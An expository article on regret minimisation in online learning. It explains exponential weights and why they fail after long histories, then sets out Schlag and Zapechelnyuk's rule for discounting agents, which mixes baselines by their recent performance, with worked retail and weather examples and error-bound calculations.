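# Guaranteeing near-baseline performance for learning agents in changing environments without a prior

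## Repeated decisions, baseline policies and regret

Regret minimisation is the study of how an agent that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision can do nearly as well as the best of a fixed list of decision rules, without any model of the world it acts in. The subject belongs to statistics, economics and computer science, and is also called "online learning" or "prediction with expert advice". Its results limit how much less the agent earns than the best rule on the list would have earned, and they hold for every possible sequence of events, including one chosen by an opponent to do harm. They guarantee no minimum reward, so if every rule on the list does badly, the agent may do badly too.

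Most of these results concern the agent's total performance over a whole run of decisions. In *Dynamic Benchmark Targeting*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2017) set the stricter requirement that the agent stay close to the best rule from every moment on, whatever has happened before, even though it cares more about the near future than the distant future.

### The setting

In each period, the agent picks an action, then the world takes a state, and the action and state together determine a reward between 0 and 1. Any bounded payoffs can be rescaled to this range. There are no assumptions about how the states arise, so they may follow a simple random process, a process that changes halfway through, or no describable process at all.

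Schlag and Zapechelnyuk use the example of a retailer who decides each morning how many units of a product to hold in stock. Restocking is free, but unsold units cost money to store overnight. The state is the day's demand. If the retailer starts the day with s units and sells y of them, her profit is πy − c(s − y), where π is the profit on each unit sold and c is the cost of storing each unsold unit.

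Suppose the shop earns 3 for each unit it sells, pays 2 to store each unsold unit, and can hold at most 10 units. Its daily profit then ranges from -20, when it stocks 10 units and sells none, to 30, when it sells all 10. Adding 20 to the profit and dividing by 50 gives a reward between 0 and 1. On a day when customers want 5 units, stocking 5 gives a profit of 15 and a reward of 0.7, while stocking 10 gives a profit of 5 and a reward of 0.5.

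### Planning with a prior

The textbook way to plan under uncertainty starts from a prior, which is a list of the environments the agent considers possible, with a probability assigned to each before any observations. The agent calculates the reward each plan would get in each environment, averages these rewards using the probabilities, and follows the plan with the highest average. As evidence arrives, it revises the probabilities by Bayes's rule.

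The plan depends on the prior from the first day. Suppose the retailer considers just two environments, one in which customers want 5 units every day and one in which they want 10. A stock of 5 earns 15 in both. A stock of 10 earns 5 in the first and 30 in the second, so if she gives the second a probability q, it earns 5 + 25q on average. She should stock 10 if q is above 0.4 and 5 if it is below. Evidence often corrects a poor choice of q, but not always. A stock of 5 sells out in both environments, so if she sees only her own sales, she can't tell which one she is in. If she starts at q = 0.3 and plans one day at a time, she will stock 5 every day and, if customers want 10, never find out that she could have sold twice as much. A retailer who planned further ahead would stock 10 once to learn which environment she is in.

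Even with foresight, an agent can do badly under some priors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealised agent that plans ahead perfectly and gives some probability to every environment in a vast class, roughly those that a computer program could generate. They proved that for any computable policy, some prior over this whole class makes AIXI follow that policy, as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above some small number. This prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, puts most of the probability on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. An agent that follows the policy makes the same observations in this environment as in the normal one, so it never gets evidence against the zero-reward outcome, and it expects to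 lose too much reward by testing for it. Leike and Hutter note that building extra exploration into the agent eases the problem, but that means departing from the plan that is optimal under the prior.

The agent therefore depends heavily on a good prior, but it may lack one it can trust for ordinary reasons. The process behind the states may break at unknown times, as when a competitor opens across the road. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk observe that models with such breaks quickly become impossible to solve, while models simple enough to solve can fit the real process so badly that they lead to seriously wrong decisions. The world may also be too complex for the agent to include in its prior. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions assume "realizability", meaning that the true environment has nonzero probability in the prior. An agent must be much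 bigger than its environment to meet that assumption, so a shop, or anything else that is part of the world it is trying to predict, cannot meet it.

### Baseline policies and regret

The alternative is to list some sensible ways of acting in the environment instead of describing it. The agent compares itself with a fixed, finite list of decision rules, called baseline policies. The retailer has two. The fixed-quantity rule restocks to the same level every morning. The replenishment rule restocks only when the stock has fallen below a threshold, and then fills it to a level above it. The fixed-quantity rule is the best choice if each day's demand is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the replenishment rule can do well if today's demand depends on yesterday's. The retailer does not know which of these conditions holds, if either does. Baselines can also come from standard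 practice in a trade, the advice of someone better informed, or the solution of a model that might be wrong. A Bayesian plan can be a baseline too, which lets the agent use a prior without relying entirely on it.

Regret against a baseline is the reward that baseline would have collected minus the reward the agent did collect. Without further qualification, "regret" means regret against whichever single baseline turns out to have the highest total. It is negative when the agent collects more than every baseline. In the usual terminology, set out in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes* (Yu, Mannor and Shimkin, 2009), an algorithm is "no-regret" if its regret divided by the number of periods goes to zero as the run gets longer. Despite the name, the algorithm's total regret can still grow.

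The no-regret problem began with a 1957 paper by the statistician James Hannan. At each stage, his method plays a good reply to a smoothed record of the opponent's past moves. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, suggest that the 1957 paper's cryptic style helped keep it obscure. Computer scientists rediscovered the work in the 1990s.

How low an agent can keep its regret depends on the feedback it gets. Under full feedback, it learns after each period what every baseline would have earned, while under bandit feedback it learns only what its own choice earned. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the stock market as an example of full feedback, since an investor can look up the price of shares she did not buy, and medical treatment as an example of bandit feedback, since nobody observes how a patient would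 have fared on the other drug. The retailer has full feedback if she knows how many customers came. If she only counts sales, on a day when she sells out she knows only that demand was at least as large as her stock. What follows assumes full feedback and that the agent's actions do not affect later states or rewards, because the guarantee can fail altogether in environments that react to the agent.

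### Exponential weights

The obvious rule of following whichever baseline has earned the most so far can fail completely. Suppose baseline A earns 0.5 and baseline B earns 0 in period 1. After that, B earns 1 and A earns 0 in even periods, and the reverse holds in odd periods. In every period after the first, the baseline that was leading at the start earns 0. The agent therefore earns nothing after period 1, while each baseline averages about 0.5 per period.

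Exponential weights, also known as Hedge, avoids this by moving between baselines gradually. In each period the agent does the following.

1. Add up the reward G(i) that each baseline i would have earned so far.
2. Give baseline i the weight e^(ηG(i)), where η is a positive number, the learning rate.
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, which turns them into probabilities.
4. Follow the recommendation of one baseline, drawn with these probabilities, and then observe what every baseline earned.

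The agent hardly distinguishes between the baselines when η is close to zero, and it follows the leader again when η is very large. Many papers use losses (1 minus the reward) and give a baseline less weight the more it has lost. Switching from rewards to losses multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) is a recent paper that uses the reward form as a building block.

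In a three-day example with η = 1, the retailer starts with an empty shop. Her fixed-quantity rule restocks to 5 units, and her replenishment rule restocks to 10 whenever the stock is below 6. Demand is 10 on the first day, 5 on the second and 0 on the third.

| Day | Demand | Reward, fixed quantity | Reward, replenishment | Probability, fixed quantity | Probability, replenishment | Agent's expected reward |
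|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.574 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.095 |
| Total | | 1.6 | 1.5 | | | 1.530 |

On day 1 neither rule has a score yet, so both weights are e^0 = 1 and the agent chooses each rule with probability 0.5. The replenishment rule scores 1 that day and the fixed-quantity rule scores 0.7. On day 2 the weights are e^1 ≈ 2.718 for replenishment and e^0.7 ≈ 2.014 for fixed-quantity, so the agent chooses the fixed-quantity rule with probability 2.014/4.732, or 0.426. By the morning of day 3 the fixed-quantity rule has a total of 1.4 and a weight of 4.055, the replenishment rule has a total of 1.5 and a weight of 4.482, and the probability of choosing the fixed-quantity rule has risen to 0.475. The fixed-quantity rule finishes with the higher total, 1.6. The agent's regret against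 it is 0.07, and the agent finishes 0.03 above the replenishment rule.

When actions are quantities, the agent can do what Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's decision maker does and take the weighted average of the recommendations instead of choosing one by lottery. On day 1 this means stocking 7.5 units. Averaging earns at least as much as the lottery does on average, provided the reward is concave in the action (each further unit adds no more than the one before), as the retailer's profit is. In this example the two methods give the same figures on all three days.

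### The whole-run bound

The regret of exponential weights has a limit that holds for every sequence of rewards, and the proof is short. Let there be n baselines and T periods, and follow the sum of all the weights. It starts at n. In each period it grows by the average of e^(η × reward) over the baselines, taken with the agent's current probabilities. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) caps this growth factor at e^(ηm + η²/8), where m is the agent's expected reward in that period. After T periods, then, the sum is at most n × e^(ηM + η²T/8), with M the agent's expected total. But the sum is also at least as large as the weight of the best baseline alone, which is e^(ηG\*) if that baseline has earned G\*. Putting the two together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

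G\* − M ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the cost of starting out with no idea which baseline is good, and a higher learning rate makes it smaller. The second is the cost of reacting to what may be noise, and a higher learning rate makes it larger. Their sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln n / T), where

expected regret ≤ √((T ln n)/2).

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this bound to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. The expectation is only over the agent's own random draws, and the proof does not assume that the environment is random.

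For 10,000 periods and 10 baselines, the learning rate is about 0.043 and the bound is about 107 units of reward, which averages 1.1% of the maximum reward per period. A run four times as long doubles the bound, which halves the average regret it allows per period. With 100 baselines instead of 10, the bound rises only to about 152. The bound is loose over short runs. In the three-day example, with η = 1, it allows a regret of 1.07 out of a possible 3, while the actual regret is 0.07.

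No algorithm can improve on the upper bound in general. If every reward is the toss of a fair coin, 0 or 1, any agent earns T/2 on average, but the luckiest of the n baselines earns more. Seldin gives its lead as √((T ln n)/2) in the limit of many periods and many baselines. This matches the upper bound down to the constant, which is rare in this field.

Setting the learning rate above requires knowing T in advance. An agent that does not know T can use a rate that falls over time, 2√(ln n / t) in period t. The bound then becomes √(T ln n), about 152 in the example with 10 baselines, and it holds no matter when the run stops.

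### Discounting

So far, a reward in the last period has counted as much as one in the first. A retailer who could earn interest on her money would value earlier profits more. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a reward k periods away counts δ^k times as much as one now. In Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's example, an annual interest rate of 5% gives a daily discount factor of e^(−0.05/365), about 0.999863. At that rate, a day's profit counts 95% as much if it comes a year later, and half as much if it comes nearly fourteen years later.

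To keep discounted rewards on the same scale as single ones, they multiply the sum by 1 − δ. Seen from period t, the agent's normalised future reward is

(1 − δ) × (r(t) + δ r(t+1) + δ² r(t+2) + …),

where r(t) is the reward in period t. A reward of 1 in every period gives exactly 1. A retailer who earned nothing for a year and the maximum on every day after that would have 0.951, so at this rate of interest even a lost year costs less than 5%. The retailer can work out this figure afresh every morning, looking only at the days still to come, whereas the whole-run bound covers a total that starts on day 1, and an agent with a good early record can satisfy it while trailing the best baseline for years.

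## Writing down a guarantee that holds after every history

A retailer who looks only at the days still to come needs a guarantee about those days. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk define one for a fixed discount factor δ. Let U(t0) be the agent's normalised future reward seen from period t0, and let U_i(t0) be the normalised future reward from following baseline i in every period from t0 on. The agent's decision rule has error bound ε if

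U(t0) ≥ max_i U_i(t0) − ε

for every period t0 = 1, 2, 3, … and for every sequence of states.

This condition means that on any day t0, after any history, the agent's future reward is at most ε below the best baseline's. It covers every history because it applies to every period and every sequence of states, and any finite history is the beginning of some sequence. The best baseline can depend on the starting day. For example, the fixed-quantity rule may do better from January on, while the replenishment rule may do better from June on. The agent is always compared with following a single baseline from t0 on, not with switching between baselines.

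With ε = 0.05 and a daily discount factor of 0.999863, the retailer could use up this allowance by falling short of the best baseline by 0.05 of her profit range every day for ever, which is 2.50 a day on a range of 50. She could also use up nearly all of it by earning 50 a day less than the best baseline for the first year and matching it after that. The bound limits a discounted average, so it does not rule out a terrible day or even a few terrible months.

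### A sure inequality with a constant ε

The inequality contains no expectation, so it has to hold for the states that actually occur, even if the retailer has an unlucky run of demand. She can't calculate either side on the morning of day t0, because both depend on customers who have not come yet. She knows only that the gap between them is at most ε.

The bound must also stay the same as time passes. Under the whole-run bound, good early years can make up for bad later ones, but here they can't, because U(t0) leaves out everything before t0.

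### Keeping to a rule without a commitment

The economists Schlag and Zapechelnyuk require the guarantee to hold at every t0 because the retailer isn't bound to the rule she chose on day 1 and can reconsider it each morning. If the rule's prospects have become much worse than a baseline's, she will drop it, and a guarantee that assumed she would keep following it is worthless. Economists call a plan dynamically consistent if the person who made it still wants to follow it whenever she looks at it again. An error bound of ε gives a weak form of dynamic consistency, because she can never gain more than ε by abandoning the rule for one of the baselines.

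Schlag and Zapechelnyuk compare their condition with subgame perfection in game theory, which requires a player's strategy to be a best reply after every history, including histories that should never arise if everyone plays as planned. The approximate version requires the strategy only to be within ε of a best reply, and how strong this requirement is depends on the date at which ε is measured. In *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (2003), Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson measure ε at the moment when the player would deviate, and show that this is stronger than Roy Radner's earlier version, which measures it from the start of the game.

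The retailer's interest rate shows how much stronger a guarantee after every history is than one that holds only on day 1. At 5% a year, everything after year 60 has a total weight of about 0.0498 seen from day 1. A rule that matched the best baseline for 60 years and then earned nothing forever would therefore pass a test with ε = 0.05 on day 1, but in year 61 it could be 1.0 behind the best baseline.

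The analogy with subgame perfection is limited, because the retailer compares her performance with the baselines on a list, not with the best possible reply to her environment. She may still wish she had used a rule that was not on the list, or had switched baselines on the right days.

### Sun, then rain

Exponential weights badly fails the new definition when it is run on the entire past. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk show this with a forecasting problem. Each day the agent states a probability a of rain, and it earns a if it rains and 1 − a if the sun shines. One baseline always forecasts rain (a = 1) and the other always forecasts sun (a = 0). The sun shines for the first T days, and it rains every day after that.

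After T sunny days and k rainy ones, the Sun baseline has a total of T and the Rain baseline has a total of k. With learning rate η, the weight on Rain, which is also the agent's forecast, is

1 / (1 + e^(η(T − k))).

This stays below one half until k reaches T. So from the first rainy day on, the agent earns less than 0.5 a day for T days, and at most 1 a day afterwards. The Rain baseline earns 1 every day. Seen from the first rainy day, the agent's shortfall is therefore more than

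½ (1 − δ^T).

For any δ below 1, this approaches 1/2 as T grows, so no error bound below 1/2 can hold.

Exponential weights does even worse than the argument requires. Suppose ten years of sun are followed by rain, and the agent uses η ≈ 0.028, the learning rate that minimises the whole-run bound for two baselines over twenty years. The weight on Rain stays below 1% for the first nine and a half years of rain. The table gives the shortfall measured from the first rainy day, discounted at 5% a year.

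| Years of sun before the rain | Least shortfall for any rule that keeps half its weight on Sun for as many years of rain | Shortfall of exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

An agent that ignored the evidence and forecast 0.5 every day would earn 0.5 whatever the weather and never be more than 0.5 behind.

The same performance looks excellent when counted from day 1. After ten years of sun and ten of rain, each baseline has been right on 3,650 days. The agent has collected about 3,649.5 units, so its regret is about half a unit, far below the roughly 50 that the whole-run bound allows. The total doesn't show that the agent earned nearly all of its reward in the first decade and almost none in the second.

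Schlag and Zapechelnyuk extend the lower bound of 1/2 to a whole class of rules. These rules mix the baselines' recommendations, treat all baselines alike, and never give a baseline less weight because it earned more. They fail because, however long one baseline's recent winning streak, some earlier history leaves another baseline with more weight. The class includes regret matching, which weights each baseline in proportion to the agent's past regret against it, and smooth fictitious play, which gives a slightly randomised best reply to the past frequencies of states.

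### Very patient and infinitely patient

Economists often model a very patient agent as an infinitely patient one, which cares only about its long-run average reward. Exponential weights works well for such an agent in the weather problem. The rain outlasts the sunny days, however many come first, so the agent learns to forecast rain and its long-run average reward reaches 1.

Even with a discount factor of 0.999999, three million sunny days are enough to put the agent at least 0.475 behind. For a fixed T, the loss shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1, but for a fixed δ it grows past any level below 1/2 as T increases. A guarantee for an agent with a given δ has to cover every T, so the case of fixed δ applies, and Schlag and Zapechelnyuk describe a discontinuity at δ = 1.

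This happens because the agent's record of the past can grow much longer than the future it cares about. A discounting agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − δ) periods on average, which is 7,300 days or twenty years at the retailer's rate of interest, but its record has no such limit. When the record is much longer than that, the agent may take too long to change its mind. A more patient agent has more time to learn after a change, but a long enough history can always make learning take longer still. A theorem about long-run averages is therefore no evidence that a rule suits a discounting agent, however close to 1 its discount factor is. By contrast, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's own rule, which mixes baselines by their recent performance, has an error bound that shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1.

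### A known last period

No such repair exists for a run with a known end. Suppose the weather forecaster retires on a fixed date, and performance is measured each morning by the average reward over the remaining days. On the last morning, only one day remains, and its weather need not have any connection with the past. The forecaster can guarantee a reward of at most 0.5, by forecasting 0.5, while one of the two baselines will earn 1. Every rule therefore has an error bound of at least 1/2.

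The difficulty starts before the last day. If a fair coin decides the weather on each remaining day, whichever baseline turns out luckier will beat any forecaster by an average of about 0.12 a day with ten days left, and about 0.04 a day with a hundred. Some sequence of weather must produce a gap at least as large as the average, so the error bound near the end can't be smaller than these figures.

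The impossibility comes from a future that shrinks to a single period. It doesn't arise in an endless run with discounting, because one day never counts for more than 1 − δ of the future. It also doesn't arise for an agent that always looks a fixed number of days ahead, with the window moving forward each day. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk note that their approach carries over to that case if the window is long enough.

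### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Fudenberg and Levine took an early step towards this definition in *Conditional Universal Consistency* (1995; journal version 1999). Their player sorts periods into categories, for example by what happened in the previous period, and within each category plays a slightly randomised best reply to the frequencies seen so far. They call a procedure conditionally consistent if its long-run average payoff is nearly as high as if the player had known the frequencies in each category from the start.

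Fudenberg and Levine also prove that, for any strategy and any ε, some procedure of this kind does at most ε worse than that strategy for every history and every set of decreasing weights on the periods that add up to 1. This is stronger than Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's result in one respect, because a single procedure works for all discount factors, while their rule requires δ as an input. But Fudenberg and Levine always measure performance from period 1. Decreasing weights that add up to 1 can't give period t more than 1/t, so a year that begins after a century of trading counts for at most 1%. The player could lose everything in that year and barely violate the guarantee. The result also covers only one comparison strategy at a time, not the best of a list.

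In *Decision Making in Uncertain and Changing Environments*, the working paper behind the 2017 article, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2009) call a rule "sequentially ε-optimal" if, after every history, its expected discounted future reward is within ε of every baseline's. The guarantee therefore starts afresh in every period, even after the agent's own mistakes, so a retailer who misread yesterday's order has no reason to abandon the rule today.

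The 2009 definition lets the states react to the agent's past actions, but the proof evaluates each baseline only on the states that occurred while the agent was acting. It does not cover what a baseline would have earned if its own actions had led to different states. The 2017 article removes this ambiguity by requiring that the states do not depend on the agent. It also replaces the inequality in expectation with one that always holds, which is possible because its agent averages the recommendations instead of choosing one at random.

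In recent machine learning, "discounted regret" means something different. Yang, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret*, use it for regret that gives most weight to the latest periods and less to earlier ones, so it measures how the agent has done lately and not how it will do from now on. Part of their mathematics carries over all the same. They show that regret of this kind is a weighted average of interval regrets, meaning regrets counted over stretches of consecutive periods. The same rearrangement works looking forward. If R(t0, L) is the agent's regret against baseline i over the L periods that begin at t0, then

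U_i(t0) − U(t0) = (1 − δ)² × (R(t0, 1) + δ R(t0, 2) + δ² R(t0, 3) + …).

An agent with low regret over every stretch therefore has a low error bound. However, for the general convex losses that Yang and colleagues consider, the limit on interval regret grows with the square root of the stretch's length and, slowly, with the length of the whole run. A limit of that form can't provide a single ε that holds forever for an agent with no end date.

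### Assumptions to state with the guarantee

An error bound means little without the conditions under which it holds. Four of them belong beside any claim of this kind.

- Rewards lie within known limits. The error bound is a fraction of the range between them, so a rare but enormous loss that stretches the range also makes the guarantee weaker in money. With no limits at all, a single day could cost more than any ε allows.
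- Either the agent can average recommendations and its reward is concave in the action, or it chooses by lottery. A shop that sells flour by weight can stock 7.5 units, but a doctor cannot prescribe the average of two drugs. With a lottery, the inequality holds only in expectation over the agent's own random draws, and an unlucky series of draws can break it.
- The agent has full feedback. It need not observe the states themselves, and some error is tolerable. In the 2009 paper, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk let noise make up 10% of every observed reward. This raises their bound by about 11% if the noise has the same average for the agent and all the baselines. If it flatters some of them, the bound can rise by up to a further 0.11 on the scale from 0 to 1.
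- The states and the baselines' recommendations do not depend on what the agent does. This is easy to violate without noticing. A retailer who starts the day with 10 units and sells 2 cannot start the next day with 5 unless she can send stock back, so yesterday's choice limits today's. The replenishment rule must also work from the stock it would have had itself, not from what is on her shelves. When the environment does react to the agent, a low error bound may be out of reach for every rule, a problem that Schlag and Zapechelnyuk examined for repeated games in *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (2012).

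## Mixing baselines by their recent performance: a rule and its error bound

Exponential weights fails after a long sunny spell because its record of the past keeps growing. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk keep the algorithm but limit the record to at most the last m − 1 periods, and they use every record length up to that limit at once. In each period the agent does the following.

1. For each look-back length k from 0 to m − 1, add up what each baseline would have earned over the last k periods. Anything before the first period counts as 0.
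2. For each k, turn these totals into scores by exponential weights with learning rate η. For k = 0 there is no record, so each of the n baselines scores 1/n.
3. Average the m scores of each baseline. The averages add up to 1.
4. Use the averages as weights, and take the weighted average of the baselines' recommendations.

The agent sets m and η once and never changes them. It has to store only the last m − 1 rewards of each baseline.

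### One forecast by hand

Take the weather forecaster again, with the Rain and Sun baselines, and let m = 4 and η = 1. It rained yesterday and the day before, after ten years of sun.

| Look-back k | Days counted, latest first | Total for Rain | Total for Sun | Score for Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | rain | 1 | 0 | 0.731 |
| 2 | rain, rain | 2 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 3 | rain, rain, sun | 2 | 1 | 0.731 |
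| Average | | | | 0.711 |

The forecaster announces a 71% chance of rain. Exponential weights run on the full ten years would still put it at practically zero.

If it rains again today, tomorrow's forecast will be 76.6%, and it will stay there for as long as the rain lasts. The score for k = 0 is always 0.5, and the scores for the other short look-backs never get close to 1. With m = 4, the forecaster therefore loses 0.234 a day to the Rain baseline in endless rain. A larger m reduces this loss, because the short look-backs become a smaller share of the average, but it also makes the forecaster slower to respond when the weather changes.

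This rule gives recent days more weight, since yesterday's weather enters three of the four scores and the weather three days ago enters only one. Treating all days in a single fixed look-back alike would be simpler, but Schneider and Vodrahalli (2024) proved in *Online Learning with Bounded Recall* that any rule that depends on the last M rewards but ignores their order loses a constant amount per period in some environment. A larger M does not bring that amount down to zero.

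When the agent can't average its actions, it makes a new draw in every period to pick one baseline, using the averaged scores as probabilities. It can also draw in two steps, first picking k at random from 0 to m − 1 and then picking a baseline using the scores for that k as probabilities. The guarantee then holds only on average over the draws, but the draws add little uncertainty at the retailer's daily discount factor. The standard deviation of the normalised future reward is at most 0.004, because each day contributes little to the total.

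### The error bound

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's main theorem gives the settings and the guarantee that follows from them. For a discount factor δ and n baselines, let

η = 2^(4/3) × ((1 − δ) ln n)^(1/3) and m = η / (2(1 − δ)),

with m rounded to an even whole number. The rule then has the error bound

ε = (3/4) × (2(1 − δ) ln n)^(1/3) + (7/96) × (2(1 − δ) ln n)^(2/3).

For the retailer with two baselines and 5% annual interest, 1 − δ is about 0.000137 and ln n is 0.693. So 2(1 − δ) ln n is 0.00019, and its cube root is 0.0575. Three quarters of that is 0.0431. The second term adds only 0.0002, so ε = 0.043. The learning rate η is twice the cube root, or 0.115, and m is 420.

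On any morning, after any history of demand, the retailer's future profits are therefore worth at least as much as those of her better rule, minus 4.3% of the daily profit range. With a range of 50, that is 2.17 a day, or about a seventh of the 15 she earns on a day when she stocks and sells 5 units.

The bound is weaker for an agent that decides less often. In the table, the interest rate is fixed at 5% a year, and the values of m and η are for two baselines.

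| Decisions | δ | m | η | ε, 2 baselines | ε, 4 baselines | ε, 10 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.999863 | 420 | 0.115 | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Weekly | 0.999039 | 114 | 0.220 | 8.3% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| Monthly | 0.995842 | 44 | 0.358 | 13.7% | 17.3% | 20.6% |

These are Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's figures except for the last one. They print 20.1%, but their formula gives 20.6%.

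In every row, the retailer looks ahead twenty years on average. That is 7,300 decisions if she decides daily but only 240 if she decides monthly, so each monthly mistake takes up a larger part of the future she cares about. Because of the cube root, she needs about eight times as many decisions within the same horizon to halve the bound.

### Why the bound holds

The scores for look-back k are the ones exponential weights would give today if it had started k periods ago with an empty record. The rule is therefore equivalent to running m copies of exponential weights in parallel. One new copy starts in every period and runs for m periods, so there is always one copy of each age from 0 to m − 1. The agent plays the average of their actions. When the reward is concave in the action, the agent earns at least the average of what the copies would earn, so its regret against any baseline is at most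 their average regret.

For a fixed period t0 and a fixed baseline, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk add up the regret from t0 onward, copy by copy instead of day by day.

A copy that starts at t0 or later is an ordinary run of exponential weights lasting m periods. The whole-run bound limits its regret to (ln n)/η + ηm/8. Discounting can't push the regret above this limit, because the same bound covers every shorter stretch from the copy's first day. Each copy has a 1/m share in the agent's action, and one starts in every period. Since the normalised discount weights of all the periods from t0 on add up to 1, these copies together contribute at most

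(ln n)/(ηm) + η/8.

The loss of copies already running at t0 is harder to bound, since the rewards they have seen may favor the wrong baseline. If a copy has run for s periods, then at worst another baseline earned 1 in each of them and the baseline in question earned 0. The other baseline then leads by s at t0, which can add up to s to the copy's ordinary regret. But the copy has only m − s periods left to run, and it can't lose more than 1 in each. Apart from small terms, its loss from t0 on is therefore at most the smaller of s and m − s. This bound is largest, at m/2, for a copy halfway through its run.

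Adding up these losses over all ages gives m²/4. Each copy has a share of 1/m, and no period counts for more than 1 − δ, so the copies already running contribute about

(1 − δ)m/4.

The error bound is roughly the sum of three terms. Two come from the whole-run bound: (ln n)/(ηm) for ignorance and η/8 for noise. The third, (1 − δ)m/4, is for unlearning. Their product is (1 − δ)(ln n)/32, which does not depend on η or m. Because the terms are positive and their product is fixed, their sum is smallest when they are equal, and setting them equal gives exactly the η and m of the theorem. For the daily retailer, each term is 0.0144 and the sum is 0.0431. The small terms omitted from this sum account for the second part of the formula for ε.

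The whole-run bound balances only the errors from ignorance and noise, so it has a square root where this one has a cube root. This bound also includes the error from unlearning, which keeps the memory short. The learning rate of 0.115 is the best under the whole-run bound for a run of 420 periods. The retailer cares about the next twenty years on average, but she looks back at most 419 days. As an agent becomes more patient, its best memory length grows more slowly than its horizon. If the horizon is a thousand times as long, the best memory is only a hundred times as long.

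Schneider and Vodrahalli proved that any rule using only the last M rewards must lose on the order of 1/√M per period in some environments. The losses from ignorance and noise under Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's rule add up to √(ln n / (2m)), so they shrink at that rate, and using the same memory better could improve only the constant. Some other rule, perhaps one with a longer memory, may still have a lower error bound. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk did not show that their rule is the best possible, and they name a lower bound for all rules as the natural next step.

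Suppose the forecaster uses m = 420 and η = 0.115, and rain begins after ten years of sun, as in the example where exponential weights did badly. The forecast chance of rain reaches 50% after about three and a half months and 97% after seven. It never rises above 98.5%, because some copies are always too new to have learned anything. Discounted at 5% a year from the first rainy day, the total shortfall is about 0.029, and it would be the same after a century of sun. The shortfall for exponential weights on the full record is 0.39. The forecaster's shortfall stays below the bound of 0.043 because this weather contains no noise to mislead the agent.

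### Spreading out the restarts

An agent could also forget the past by running one copy of exponential weights at a time and restarting it every m periods. This rule works too, but a hostile environment can exploit its fixed schedule. If the best baseline changes halfway between two restarts, the old baseline can have a lead of up to m/2, and only m/2 periods remain for the new one to overcome it. The copy can therefore favor the wrong baseline for nearly all of those periods.

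Schlag and Zapechelnyuk arrived at their rule by asking how to conceal the restart dates. Averaging over look-back lengths conceals them by spreading the restarts evenly. Every day, one copy restarts and another is halfway to its next restart, so when the best baseline changes, only a few copies are at their most vulnerable age. The average loss from unlearning is then m/4 instead of m/2, and it's the same every day, so an opponent gains nothing from knowing m, η and the entire procedure.

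Drawing the look-back length at random protects the agent in the same way. The opponent may know the odds for each length, but it must choose the weather without knowing which length the forecaster will draw.

### Choosing the baselines

The theorem holds for any list of baselines, and Schlag and Zapechelnyuk leave open how to choose it. An extra baseline raises the target if it is the best one, but it also raises the error bound. The number of baselines affects the bound only through (1 − δ) ln n, so squaring the number has the same effect as doubling 1 − δ. Going from two baselines to four raises the retailer's error bound about as much as a rise in the interest rate from 5% to 10% would. Her error bound would be 8.2% with a hundred baselines and 11.9% with a million, though she would have to track what each one would have earned.

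This low error bound depends on exponential weights. In their 2009 working paper, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk used a form of regret matching that gradually discounts old rewards. Its error bound grows with the square root of n and shrinks only with the fourth root of 1 − δ. For the daily retailer, the 2009 formula gives a bound of 24% with two baselines and 51% with ten, compared with 4.3% and 6.5% for the later rule.

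How much the baselines differ matters more than how many there are. The theorem states the error bound as a fraction of the full range of rewards, which is 50 a day for the shop. The proof needs only the largest gap between the baselines' rewards within a single day, because adding the same amount to every baseline's reward doesn't change the exponential weights. The retailer's fixed-quantity rule holds 5 units and her replenishment rule never holds more than 10. Their daily profits differ by at most 15, and only when customers want at least 10 units does the gap get that large. If she divides profits by 15 instead of 50 before applying the mixing rule, the same proof gives an error bound of 4.3% of 15, or 0.65 a day instead of 2.17. Adding a third rule that always stocks 8 units leaves the largest gap at 15 and raises the bound to 0.76.

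The guarantee can be useless when the baselines' payoffs differ widely. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk give the example of an investor who decides each week between cash, a bet that the S&P 500 will rise and a bet that it will fall. Cash pays 0.1% a week, and each bet either doubles the stake or loses all of it. They say that, for a sufficiently patient investor, their strategy is almost as safe as cash and could earn much more. But even with the better bound of 2017, an investor who discounts at 5% a year has an error bound of 9.7% of the payoff range. That range is twice her stake, so the guarantee allows her to fall short of cash by 19% of the stake every week. She would need an average horizon of about 140 million years to reduce that shortfall to the 0.1% that cash pays.

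The guarantee also helps little if every baseline is poor. Suppose the shop is in a village where one customer comes each day. Stocking 5 units loses 5 a day and stocking 10 loses 15. The guarantee allows the retailer to lose 5.65 a day, slightly more than the better of her two rules loses. Averaging the two recommendations can't reduce the loss below 5, because every mixture of them is at least 5 units.

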